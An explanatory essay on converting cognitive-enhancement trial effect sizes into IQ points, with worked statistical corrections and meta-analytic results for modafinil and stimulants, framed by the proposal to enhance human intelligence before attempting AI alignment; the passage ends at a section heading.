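# Converting cognitive enhancement effect sizes into IQ points and alignment research output

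## Effect sizes, IQ points and the plan to enhance people first

Cognitive enhancement means making people better at thinking, whether with a drug, a weak current through the scalp, more sleep, practice or a genetic change. Researchers rarely report the results in IQ points. Trials use different tests, and a memory score out of 20 can't be compared directly with a reaction time in milliseconds, so researchers divide the gain by the spread of scores and report a standardized effect size. Estimating the practical effect then requires converting the effect size into IQ points, IQ points into a change in one person's work, and that change into the output of a whole research field.

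The answer matters especially to some people who worry about artificial intelligence. They believe humans need to become much smarter before anyone builds an AI far more capable than people, because today's researchers will not manage to make such an AI safe.

### The enhancement-first plan

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue goals people would endorse. The problem is most worrying for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at everything from science to strategy. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction.

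The enhancement-first plan is to raise human intelligence before superintelligence exists, so that the enhanced people can solve alignment. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They make the case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, has written most of the detailed discussion.

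Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is probably solvable, but they doubt that present researchers could recognize a solution. They compare the situation to alchemy. An alchemist who thinks he can turn lead into gold doesn't know what a nuclear physicist who really can do it knows, and in principle he should be able to notice the difference, but alchemists fooled themselves for centuries. People usually survive such mistakes. The experiment fails, the theory's defenders eventually retire, and the field moves on. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure with superintelligence would leave no chance to try again.

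Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might do better by catching themselves rationalizing, correcting for it, and reaching the point where an idea they expect to work does work. Einstein is the model because he reached general relativity from thin evidence, long before satellite clocks could have given physicists strong evidence for it. Much of what Yudkowsky and Soares describe is good calibration and honesty with oneself, which IQ tests don't measure. The plan assumes that those qualities rise, or at least can rise, along with the ability that the tests do measure.

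Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement starts from a shortage of ideas. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that harming is easier than helping, since anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Trial and error makes up for a lack of understanding when people can try repeatedly, but when they get only one attempt they have to understand the problem in advance, so extra brainpower should help the careful more than the reckless. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) says the current population can't do the necessary philosophical work in the few decades it probably has. In a 2026 discussion of grants for enhancement research, *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, Benson-Tilsen expected more brainpower to give a relatively better chance at alignment, "though maybe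 not a high chance".

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against handing alignment research to AI because an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and nobody has a way to check whether its proposal is safe. Enhanced humans would at least come "pre-aligned", with the same kind of brain and the same basic social motives as everyone else. But the plan depends on AI companies shutting down first, which is a demanding condition. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect enhanced researchers to win a race against the AI industry, and imagine a large number of them working for years or decades after the shutdown. A shorter statement, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds benefits that would remain even if alignment proved too hard. Smarter people might design better treaties and institutions, and faster medical progress would weaken the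 case for rushing to build superhuman AI.

The plan has drawn many objections. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* (2026) pointed out that an enhanced child born today will not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, which is too late if human-level AI arrives within 15. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) rejects the "pre-aligned" premise, but it concerns people many steps beyond anyone alive, while Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise for modest, gradual enhancement of people who are already visibly altruistic. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists other reasons for doubt, including the possibility that very smart people would be drawn to building AI, as many already are, and that alignment research could speed up and still come too late. A commenter whose own company works on gene editing wrote,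 in a discussion titled *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, that the most likely way to solve alignment is still for smart people to work on it now.

Nearly all of these critics accept that enhancement works but dispute what would follow. How much smarter any method makes people is a separate question, and answering it starts with the numbers in trial reports.

### From a trial to a number

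The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average.

Suppose 200 volunteers try to memorize a list of 20 words. Half have taken a drug and half a placebo. The placebo group recalls 10 words on average, with an SD of 3 words, and the drug group recalls 10.9. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the gap between the groups divided by the SD:

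SMD = (10.9 − 10) / 3 = 0.3

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person on the drug did better than about 62% of the people on placebo. By convention, researchers call an SMD of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because the SMD isn't measured in words, they can compare it with an SMD from a different test. The statistic is designed for such comparisons, but it doesn't show which ability was tested, so an SMD of 0.3 for pressing a button quickly looks the same as an SMD of 0.3 for reasoning.

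IQ scores are also based on SDs. A test publisher gives the test to a large sample of the population, ranks the results and fits them to a normal (bell) curve with an average of 100 and an SD of 15. A person with an IQ of 115 is one SD above average, and a person with 130 is two. IQ points show where someone stands relative to other people, not how much ability they have, so someone at 150 does not have one and a half times the ability of someone at 100.

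One SD is 15 IQ points, so an SMD of 0.3 equals 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. But it could be badly wrong to conclude that the word-list drug has made people 4.5 IQ points smarter, for reasons that have to do with what goes into a test score.

### What goes into a test score

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. General intelligence, or g, is the common statistical factor that captures this pattern. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe how John Carroll later re-examined more than 400 studies and found the pattern in all of them. A general component accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes more. When a large group takes two quite different sets of tests, the g factors calculated from each set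 agree closely. The cause of the pattern is still unknown.

A person may score well on a test because they are generally intelligent, good at that type of test (memory tests, say), or good at the specific skill the test requires. They may also just have had a good day, as Deary and colleagues point out. A drug could raise the score through any of the first three, and the SMD would be the same in each case.

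A test's g-loading is its correlation with general intelligence, or g. If g accounts for 40% of the variation in a typical test, the typical loading is the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63. Tests with higher loadings are better at predicting outcomes outside testing. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that, among the subtests of the main Wechsler test for adults, those with strong loadings generally predicted school grades and class rank well, while those with weak loadings predicted them poorly. But an enhancement that raises scores on a highly loaded test may not raise general intelligence, because the loading describes how people differ from each other before any intervention. For example, someone who practises the puzzles in an IQ test can raise their score on a highly loaded test without getting better at anything else.

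Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. Good IQ tests are very reliable, but a three-minute computer task in a drug trial may not be. An SMD divides the gain by the spread of scores. Random error widens that spread, so a noisy test makes a real gain look smaller than it is.

Range restriction has the opposite effect. It occurs when a selected group, such as students or researchers, has a narrower spread of ability than the population. If the 200 volunteers above were all university students, their SD on the word list might be 3 words while the whole population's was 4.5. The drug would still add 0.9 words, but measured against the population's spread, the SMD would be only 0.2, which converts to 3 IQ points instead of 4.5.

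A narrow range also weakens correlations, which is important when estimating how much intelligence matters among scientists. Test ceilings have the same effect. In *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (2026), a group of mathematically gifted children averaged 16.6 on an arithmetic subtest with a maximum of 19. The researchers warned that the correlations they found with other subtests were probably too low because so many scores were near the maximum.

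Deary and colleagues report that intelligence at about age 11 correlates at up to 0.8 with later school examination results, and moderately with performance at work. They also stress that g is "far from being all that matters". In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen likewise uses "intelligence" in a sense that includes wisdom, creativity, taste and good judgment, with IQ as a proxy for all of them mainly because it is easy to measure.

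### How rare very high scores are

On a normal curve, each further SD above the mean makes a person rarer by a larger factor than the last. Moving from +1 to +2 SD makes a person about seven times rarer, while moving from +5 to +6 SD makes them nearly 300 times rarer.

| Above average | IQ | About one person in | Expected among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 115 | 6 | 1.3 billion |
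| +2 SD | 130 | 44 | 180 million |
| +3 SD | 145 | 740 | 11 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| +5 SD | 175 | 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 billion | 8 |
| +7 SD | 205 | 800 billion | 0 (a 1% chance of one) |

This shape is a large part of the plan's appeal, because a modest shift of the whole curve multiplies the number of people far out on it. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* (2026) works through two cases. In the first, a random 10% of the population gains 0.5 SD, and people with an IQ of 160 or more become about seven times as common among users and about 1.6 times as common overall. In the second, only 1% use a method, but they gain 3 SD, and people with such IQs become about 5,000 times as common among users and 50 times as common overall. Both cases assume that the gain is in general intelligence and that people already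 near the top gain as much as everyone else. Benson-Tilsen calls methods that add less than 1 SD of intelligence "weak", those that add 1 to 2.5 SD "medium" and those that add more "strong", and estimates very roughly that a weak method has to reach 100 times as many people as a strong one to have the same effect on the top of the curve. The preference for strong methods rests mainly on two other claims: that extra intelligence is worth more in people who already have more of it, and that weak methods do not seem much easier to develop.

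The bottom rows of the table are calculated from the normal curve, and tests can do little to confirm them. The current Wechsler test for children was normed on a sample of 2,200. On any single score, the curve predicts that about three of those children will reach 145 and one will reach 150. Pearson's *WISC-V Technical Report 6* (2019) reports that 16 reached 150 on at least one of the test's several composite scores, and estimates that one child in 20 million has an overall IQ of 180. To score very gifted children, the publisher had to bring in a separate group of them and extend the scale. Scores far above 145 are poorly calibrated because they depend on a few people and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape. The most ambitious plans aim for +7 SD, an IQ of 205. The curve predicts one person at that level in a population about a hundred times the world's, so there is probably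 nobody to calibrate the score against.

### The links between a trial and a field

A claim that a treatment would help solve alignment requires converting the SMD in a trial into a change in test scores across the population, then into changes in general intelligence, one researcher's output, and finally the whole field's output. The gain can shrink or grow at each step.

Multiplying by 15 converts the first quantity directly into the third. This is valid only if the volunteers were as varied as the population, the test had little error, and the improvement was in general intelligence. The last condition is the most likely to fail. In Benson-Tilsen's judgment, most of the weaker methods do something narrower, such as improving alertness or focus or reducing the need for sleep. Those gains are worth having, but they are unlikely to raise the complexity of the ideas that a person can grasp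 or invent. Benson-Tilsen counts a gain as "genuine" only if people get better at solving hard problems, which rules out staying awake longer or clearing a brain fog to get back to normal. The multiplication also doesn't account for how long an effect lasts, so a drug that works for one afternoon and a change that lasts for life come out at the same number of points if their effect sizes are equal.

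A gain in intelligence could easily shrink when converted into research output, because a scientist's work also depends on knowledge, persistence, colleagues and luck. It could also grow. Benson-Tilsen thinks that going from an IQ of 130 to 160 adds far more to what a person can do for the world than going from 100 to 130, but notes that the claim still needs a citation. If that is right, the same 4.5 points would add more to what a leading researcher can do than to what an average person can, provided the researcher gains them at all.

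How much an enhancement speeds up a whole field, rather than one researcher, depends on how many people use it and what is holding the field back. Benson-Tilsen argues that more brainpower speeds up research that lacks difficult ideas more than research that is short of money, routine labour or regulatory approval. Alignment may well be short of ideas, but so is the more exploratory research into building AI, and any enhancement open to everyone would speed up both.

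## How a trial's effect size becomes IQ points

Published trials seldom meet the conditions for multiplying an SMD by 15. A reader can correct for much of this with a few lines of arithmetic if the paper reports the necessary numbers, but many papers don't. It makes sense to get the SD right first, then decide how far to believe the result, and then work out which ability has improved.

### The SD of scores and the SD of differences

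Unlike the word-list trial, many drug trials use a crossover design. Everyone takes both the drug and the placebo, in separate sessions, and half take the drug first. Each person serves as their own comparison, so the trial needs fewer people. But researchers can also calculate the effect size differently, by subtracting each person's placebo score from their drug score and dividing the average difference by the SD of those differences. Statisticians call the result d_z, but papers may label it "Cohen's d", a name also used for the ordinary SMD.

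The two SDs can be very different. A person's reaction speed is similar in both sessions, so subtracting one session from the other removes most of the variation between people. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments* gives a toy example with ten people who recognize words 17 milliseconds faster, on average, after seeing a related word. Their reaction times have an SD of about 55 milliseconds, but the differences have an SD of only 17.7. Dividing by the SD of the differences gives 0.96, and dividing by the SD of the reaction times gives 0.31. After multiplying by 15, the same 17 milliseconds would convert to either 14 IQ points or 5.

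To convert one into the other, a reader needs r, the correlation between people's scores in the two sessions:

SMD = d_z × √(2(1 − r))

*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives this formula along with several alternatives. The formula works because, when scores have the same SD in both sessions, the SD of the differences is √(2(1 − r)) times as large. If r is 0.5, this factor is 1 and the conversion changes nothing. The factor is 0.63 if r is 0.8, and 0.45 if r is 0.9. If r is below 0.5, d_z is smaller than the SMD, so the error is in the opposite direction.

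Lakens illustrates the problem with invented ratings of two films. If two separate groups of ten people give the ratings, the SMD is 1.13. If the same ten people rate both films and the numbers are unchanged, d_z is 1.50, because the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.73. The formula converts 1.50 to 1.11, which isn't quite 1.13 because one film's ratings are slightly more spread out than the other's.

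*A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* classes d_z as a signal-to-noise measure. It compares the average change with the variation in people's changes, which researchers need to know when deciding how many volunteers to recruit. It doesn't measure how far a person has moved along a scale on which one SD is 15 IQ points. For an SMD, the handbook of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, recommends dividing by the SD of the measurements, not the SD of the differences.

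If a paper gives the average and SD of the scores in each condition, the reader can do that division directly and ignore r. Often the paper gives only the result of a paired t-test, from which d_z = t/√n, where n is the number of people. The conversion then depends on r, which few papers report. *Assessing the Evidential Value of Mental Fatigue and Exercise Research* pools d_z values partly for that reason. *Does ±3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine (ecstasy) induce subjective feelings of social connection in humans*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of crossover trials, assumes an r of 0.5 and then repeats the analysis with values from 0 to 0.9. Its conclusions held up, but a conversion to IQ points is more sensitive to r. A d_z of 0.5 converts to 7.5 points if r is 0.5 but only 3.4 if r is 0.9.

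A reader can sometimes calculate r from other statistics in the paper, such as the SDs of the two sets of scores and of the differences between them. *Extracting Pre-Post Correlations for Meta-Analyses of Repeated Measures Designs* collects the equations. When that isn't possible, Cochrane suggests using a value from a similar trial and checking how much the answer changes with other plausible values.

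In a crossover trial, the drug may still be working when the placebo session begins, which usually makes its effect look smaller than it is. People also tend to do better the second time they take a test. If equal numbers take the drug first and second, this practice gain cancels out of the average difference, but it still widens the spread of scores, because half the scores on the drug come from a first attempt and half from a second. According to *Inconsistencies with formulas for the standard error of the standardized mean difference*, Cochrane's formula underestimates the effect size when scores differ appreciably between the first and second sessions.

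### Correcting for a selected sample

After that conversion, the SMD is in units of the sample's SD. IQ points use the population's, so the next correction is:

SMD in the population = SMD in the sample × (sample SD / population SD)

When a trial's participants are more alike than the general population (range restriction), dividing by their SD inflates the effect size. *Adjusting standard deviation estimates to account for homogeneity of samours* (Fitzgerald) notes that a US government funder of education research encourages trials with similar participants, because a narrow spread makes effects easier to detect. Fitzgerald took 12 studies that gave kindergarten children the same early reading test and replaced each study's SD with the national one. The effect size fell in all 12, by between 3% and 38%. *Using Extant Data to Improve Estimation of the Standardized Mean Difference* (Fitzgerald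 and Tipton, 2025) develops the idea into a set of methods for correcting the SD with outside data.

The distortion can reverse a comparison. *Standardized or simple effect size* describes an experiment on negative priming, in which people respond more slowly to something they have just had to ignore. Older adults slowed down by 86 milliseconds and younger adults by 53. But the older adults' reaction times varied much more, so their SMD was smaller, at 0.58 compared with 0.83. Anyone comparing only the SMDs would conclude that the effect was weaker in older adults.

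The ratio of SDs has to come from the test that the trial used. Suppose the students in a trial have an IQ SD of 10, two-thirds of the population's. On a memory task that correlates with IQ at 0.6, selecting them by IQ would reduce their SD only to about 89% of the population's, so using two-thirds as the ratio would understate the drug's effect. The ratio is easy to calculate for subtests of IQ tests, which have published norms, but many computer tasks in drug trials have none, so a reader has to guess.

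Textbook corrections for range restriction usually make an effect larger. A worked example in Jané's *Artifact Corrections for Effect Sizes* (2023) raises an SMD from 0.50 to 0.59 when the sample's SD is 85% of the population's. Such formulas are for relationships that selection has weakened, like the link between admission scores and grades among admitted students. In a randomized trial, selection into the sample doesn't affect who gets the drug. The raw gain stays the same and only the SD is smaller than the population's, so the SMD should fall from 0.50 to about 0.43.

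That reasoning assumes the drug would add as many words, or save as many milliseconds, in the general population as among the volunteers. If it mostly helps people who start with low scores, a trial on students will underestimate the average gain, and rescaling the SD won't fix that.

### Allowing for results that never appear

No formula can recover the results of unpublished trials, but a rough calculation shows how much they could matter. Suppose a drug has a true SMD of 0.2, worth 3 IQ points, and many teams test it, each with 50 people on the drug and 50 on a placebo. Chance typically moves a team's result up or down by about 0.2. A result must be about 0.4 or higher to be statistically significant, and roughly one team in six will get one. If only those teams publish, the average published SMD will be 0.5, and readers will credit the drug with 7.5 points instead of 3. Pooling the published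 trials in a meta-analysis doesn't help, because they were all published only if their results were significant.

Selection also happens within a single trial. Cognitive trials tend to use several tests, and a paper may emphasize the one with the best result. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a trial, again with 50 people per group, uses ten tests that correlate with each other at 0.5. The largest of the ten SMDs will average about 0.22, which converts to a gain of about 3 IQ points.

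In crossover trials, some researchers run a statistical test for carry-over and, if they find it, analyse only the first session. Cochrane's handbook describes this procedure as discredited, because chance differences between the groups at the start can also produce a positive test, and those differences distort the first session's result.

A much smaller bias makes SMDs from small samples run slightly high even when researchers report everything. Multiplying the SMD by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of people in the two groups, removes nearly all of this bias. With 20 people, the correction takes off about 4%, so the SMD for Lakens's film ratings falls from 1.13 to 1.08.

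The best protection against the larger biases is a trial whose researchers registered their main test in advance and then reported it. If there isn't one, treating the published SMD as an upper limit is safer than making up a correction.

### From a test score to general intelligence

So far the corrections have produced a better estimate of the gain on one test. Psychologists commonly write a test score as a sum:

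X = λg + s + e

X is the score and g is general intelligence, both in SDs. λ is the test's g-loading. The term s covers everything else that the test reliably measures, and e is random error. A treatment can't change random error in any consistent direction, so the average gain on the test has two possible sources:

SMD = λ × (gain in g) + (gain in s)

If the treatment acts only through g, then s doesn't change and the gain in g is SMD/λ. This is larger than the SMD because a 1 SD rise in g raises the score on a test with a loading of 0.6 by only 0.6 SD. If the treatment acts only on the specific skill, the gain in g is zero. Both possibilities, and any mixture of them, can produce the same SMD, so we can't distinguish them using a trial with a single test, however many volunteers it has.

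Multiplying a drug's SMD by λ assumes that g accounts for the same share of the drug's effect as it does of the ordinary variation in scores, and there is no reason to expect that. On a test with a loading of 0.6, this would mean that 36% (0.6 squared) of the improvement came through g. Multiplying by λ is appropriate for comparing two people who have taken nothing, because their scores differ for the ordinary reasons. If they differ by 1 SD on the test, the best guess is that they differ by λ SDs in g, since some of the gap comes from specific skills and luck.

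A related correction divides the SMD by the square root of the test's reliability. *Standardized or simple effect size* attributes it to Bobko, Roth and Bobko, and adds that few researchers outside specialist fields use it. With a reliability of 0.8, an SMD of 0.50 becomes 0.56. This corrects for random error but does not separate g from the specific skill. If a test measured only g and error, its loading would equal the square root of its reliability, and the two corrections would be the same. Dividing by λ already corrects for random error, so the result should not be divided again for reliability. The loading should also come from the general population, because loadings are usually lower among students, and dividing by too low a loading exaggerates the gain.

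### Testing whether the gain is in g

The two explanations predict different results when a trial uses several tests. If a treatment raises g by 0.3 SD and does nothing else, scores should rise by 0.24 SD on a test with a loading of 0.8, by 0.18 on one with a loading of 0.6 and by 0.12 on one with a loading of 0.4. Dividing each gain by the test's loading gives 0.3 every time. If the treatment improves one specific skill, the score on one test rises and the others don't change.

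VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, proved that this proportionality must hold whenever a treatment reaches the tests only through one common factor, and they based a significance test on it. In the extreme case, if a treatment affects one test and has no effect on another, it doesn't work through the common factor alone. Tests can fit one factor well even when a treatment acts on each of them separately. They were therefore criticizing researchers who check that a set of questions correlates well enough to fit a single factor and then assume that the factor is what causes things and responds to treatment.

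They demonstrated this on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-question survey with a good statistical record, whose original paper has more than 34,000 citations. In a study of nearly 13,000 Americans, higher scores on four of the questions were associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of dying over the next four years. The fifth question, about whether people would change anything if they could live their lives over, had almost no relation to survival. The test rejected the single-factor explanation, under which such a mismatch would have about a one in 100 billion chance of occurring. A set of intelligence tests might do better, but researchers would have to check it for each treatment.

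Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, derive a similar check differently. Researchers can estimate the ratio of two tests' loadings from how scores vary together across people, or from how much the treatment changes the scores on each test. If the treatment acts only through the common factor and the tests' errors are unrelated, the two estimates should agree. When they do, Fu and Green recommend dividing each test's scores by its loading and averaging the results, giving the most weight to the tests with the most signal relative to noise. This average estimates the gain in the common factor more precisely than any one test could.

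Extra tests can be a good use of money even apart from this check. Fu and Green imagine researchers who have 500 volunteers, one outcome measure and another $5,000 to spend. Each new measure costs $1,000 and each new volunteer costs $10. The best plan is to add one measure and 400 volunteers if the measures have a reliability of 0.75, but two measures and 300 volunteers if their reliability is only 0.4. Adding measures helps more when reliability is low, because averaging then removes more error.

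A treatment could easily raise g slightly and one skill a lot. Antidepressant trials pose a similar problem, since a drug may relieve some symptoms on a questionnaire more than others. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) models a drug's effect on each question as an average effect plus a deviation for that question, and estimates how much these deviations vary. If the same model were applied to cognitive tests, after dividing each gain by the test's g loading, little variation would point to g and a lot would point to specific skills.

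Proportional gains still wouldn't prove that g had risen. A drug that makes tired people alert, or bored people try harder, may improve every test somewhat, and the tests that demand the most concentration may well be the ones with high g loadings. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt argue that, in general, passing a proportionality test is evidence, but that evidence gets stronger only as many different treatments and outcomes pass.

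Seeing the pattern clearly also takes a lot of people. With only two tests, an ordinary parallel trial would need about 1,500 volunteers in each group to distinguish a gain of 0.24 on one test from a gain of 0.12 on the other. A crossover design or a larger set of tests would reduce the number, but trials with a few dozen people can detect only large differences between tests, such as scores improving on one test and staying the same on the rest.

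### From one subtest to a full IQ score

A full IQ test adds up several subtests. Suppose there are k of them, each with an SD of 1, and the average correlation between them is r̄. By the usual rule for the spread of a sum, the total has an SD of √(k + k(k − 1)r̄). A gain on one subtest adds the same amount to the total, so in SDs of the total it is:

Gain in full IQ = SMD / √(k + k(k − 1)r̄)

With ten subtests and an average correlation of 0.5, the divisor is √55, or about 7.4. A gain of one SD on a single subtest, 15 points on that subtest's own scale, therefore adds only 2 points to full-scale IQ. Anyone who skips this correction is treating a gain in remembering digits as a gain in intelligence.

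If every subtest gains the same amount, the total gains k times that amount. With ten subtests, the SMD on the total is 10/7.4, or about 1.35, times the SMD on each subtest, so full IQ rises by more than any single subtest score. This happens because people's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel in the total. The total is therefore less spread out than it would be if each person did equally well on every subtest, so the same gain on every subtest moves someone past more people.

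### How long the gain lasts

Crossover trials suit treatments whose effects wear off, because a lasting gain from the first session would spill over into the second. A positive result from one therefore describes people while the drug is active. To compare it with a permanent change, multiply by the share of working time that the effect covers:

Average gain = gain while active × (hours of effect / hours worked)

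Averaged over working hours, a drug that works for four hours of an eight-hour day provides half of its measured gain, or 30% if the researcher takes it on only three days out of five. Any slump afterwards lowers the average, and so does any tolerance that builds up with repeated use, which a trial with one dose per person can't detect. The average also treats 10 extra points for one hour as equal to 1 extra point for ten hours, which is right only if the value of someone's work rises linearly with their intelligence.

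### An invented trial

Thirty-six university students take a drug in one session and a placebo in another, and do the same IQ subtest in both. The paired t-test gives t = 3.0, so d_z is 3.0/√36, or 0.5. Scores in the two sessions correlate at 0.8, and the students' SD is two-thirds of the SD in the publisher's norms. The subtest has a g-loading of 0.6, and the full test has ten subtests that correlate with one another at 0.5 on average. The researchers registered the trial and its only outcome in advance, so the effect size isn't reduced for selective reporting.

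| Quantity | Calculation | In SDs | IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive answer | d_z taken as an SMD | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| Gain on the subtest, using the students' SD | 0.50 × √(2 × 0.2) | 0.32 | 4.7 |
| Gain on the subtest, using the population's SD | 0.32 × 2/3 | 0.21 | 3.2 |
| Gain in g if the drug acts only on the specific skill | none | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in g if the drug acts only through g | 0.21 / 0.6 | 0.35 | 5.3 |
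| Gain in full IQ if only this subtest moves | 0.21 / √55 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Gain in full IQ if all ten subtests gain equally | 10 × 0.21 / √55 | 0.28 | 4.3 |

Using the right SD is alone enough to remove more than half of the 7.5 points, leaving 3.2 points on the subtest. What remains is uncertain in two ways. With 36 students, the 95% confidence interval around the subtest gain runs from about 1 to 5 points, and recruiting more students would narrow it. But however many students took part, the gain in g could still be anywhere from zero to the subtest gain divided by 0.6. (Even this range assumes that the drug doesn't improve g while harming the skill, or the reverse.) If the drug wears off after half of the working day, the range for the average gain in g shrinks to between 0 and 2.6 points.

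Giving the same students the other nine subtests would help far more. If the drug acts only through g, all ten subtests should rise in proportion to their loadings, and full IQ should go up by about 5.0 points. If it acts only on the one skill, full IQ should go up by 0.4. Assuming that the students' IQs have an SD of 10 and that full scores in the two sessions correlate at 0.9, a trial of this size would measure the change with a standard error of about 0.75 points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 5.0 from 0.4. It could not distinguish 5.0 from the 4.3 points expected of a drug that only made everyone more alert and improved all ten subtests equally. To separate those, the researchers would have to compare the gains on each subtest in a much larger trial.

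## Stimulants, modafinil and creatine in IQ points

Most research on drugs that might help healthy people think better concerns three prescription medicines. Doctors prescribe the stimulants methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and d-amphetamine (an ingredient of Adderall) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil to keep people with narcolepsy awake. Modafinil in particular helps people more when they are short of sleep, but the pooled trials below tested people who had slept normally.

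### What the pooled trials found

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, ran a separate meta-analysis for each drug, using a total of 47 studies. They divided each gain by the SD of scores rather than the SD of differences, so their figures need no correction for crossover designs. Averaged over all the tests, the SMD was 0.12 for modafinil (14 studies), 0.21 for methylphenidate (24 studies) and 0.21 for d-amphetamine (10 studies). The d-amphetamine results varied so much that their 95% confidence interval, −0.06 to 0.47, includes zero.

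These averages combine tests with very different results. Methylphenidate improved recall by 0.43, sustained attention by 0.42, and holding back an automatic response (inhibitory control) by 0.27. It had almost no effect on switching between tasks (0.02) or updating the contents of working memory (0.06). This pattern is hard to explain as a rise in general intelligence (g). If methylphenidate worked only through g, recall tests would need a g-loading about seven times that of updating tests, yet working memory is one of the abilities most closely related to g. Some of the difference is noise, since only four studies measured recall and five measured updating, but variation this large between abilities would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.01).

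A small general effect is more plausible for modafinil, whose results didn't differ significantly between abilities. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), a meta-analysis of 19 trials, found no differences between abilities either. Its overall SMD was 0.10 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.15), and people who took 200 mg did no better than those who took 100 mg. Roberts and colleagues had decided that an SMD below 0.2 would be too small to matter, and modafinil's overall effect was below that.

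Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015), in *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, analyzed methylphenidate and amphetamine together across 48 studies with 1,409 participants. They also divided the mean difference by the SD of scores, in their case scores on placebo. The SMD was 0.20 for inhibitory control, 0.13 for working memory, and 0.45 for memory tested an hour to a week after learning.

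Ilieva and colleagues found too few small working memory studies with poor results, which suggests that some unfavourable results were never published. If all results were published, those of small studies would scatter evenly above and below those of large ones. A standard correction, which estimates the missing studies and adds them to the analysis, reduced the SMD from 0.13 to 0.06. Delayed memory also showed signs of publication bias, though inhibitory control did not, so the SMD of 0.45 for delayed memory is probably too high.

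Roberts and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of publication bias, although the plots for modafinil and methylphenidate looked lopsided. They left out 22 papers that didn't report the numbers they needed, and many of these had found no effect. Where a study offered a choice, they used the highest dose, the testing time closest to the drug's peak in the blood, and the hardest version of the task. Their averages are therefore closer to the drugs' effects under good conditions than to what a person taking them at work should expect.

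### The same results in IQ points

The table converts these SMDs to full-scale IQ, using the earlier example of a test with ten subtests that correlate with each other at 0.5 on average. It treats a result averaged over many tests as an equal gain on all ten subtests, and a result on one ability as a gain on one subtest with no change on the other nine.

| Drug and outcome | SMD (95% interval) | Subtests that gain | Full IQ points (95% interval) |
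|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, all tests (Roberts and colleagues) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | ten | 2.4 (0.4 to 4.2) |
| Modafinil, all tests (the 2019 meta-analysis) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) | ten | 2.0 (1.0 to 3.0) |
| Methylphenidate, all tests | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | ten | 4.2 (1.8 to 6.5) |
| d-Amphetamine, all tests | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | ten | 4.2 (−1.2 to 9.5) |
| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 (0.20 to 0.65) | one | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.3) |
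| Modafinil, memory updating | 0.28 (0.02 to 0.54) | one | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.1) |
| Both stimulants, inhibitory control | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.30) | one | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) |
| Both stimulants, working memory | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.27) | one | 0.3 (0.0 to 0.5) |

The figures for ten subtests are generous. IQ tests rely heavily on vocabulary and reasoning, and the studies behind those averages mostly tested memory, attention and mental control. Ilieva and colleagues excluded studies that measured intelligence as outside the scope of their review. To get 4.2 points from methylphenidate, we have to assume it improves reasoning and vocabulary as much as it improves the average laboratory task. If its three significant gains each applied to one subtest and the other seven didn't change, full-scale IQ would rise by only 2.3 points. Even that may be too high, since the main Wechsler test for adults doesn't count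 word-list recall or a long vigilance task toward full-scale IQ.

The volunteers were mostly in their twenties, and many were students. If the standard deviation of their scores were 90% of the population's, the 4.2 points would fall to 3.8. An ordinary tablet of methylphenidate works for only about four hours, so one tablet per eight-hour working day would add an average of 1.9 points, even if scores improved on every subtest.

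Almost all of this evidence comes from single doses. Ilieva and colleagues excluded the only repeated-dose study they found, and Roberts and colleagues used only the first day of longer trials. The estimates therefore don't account for tolerance.

### Where much larger figures come from

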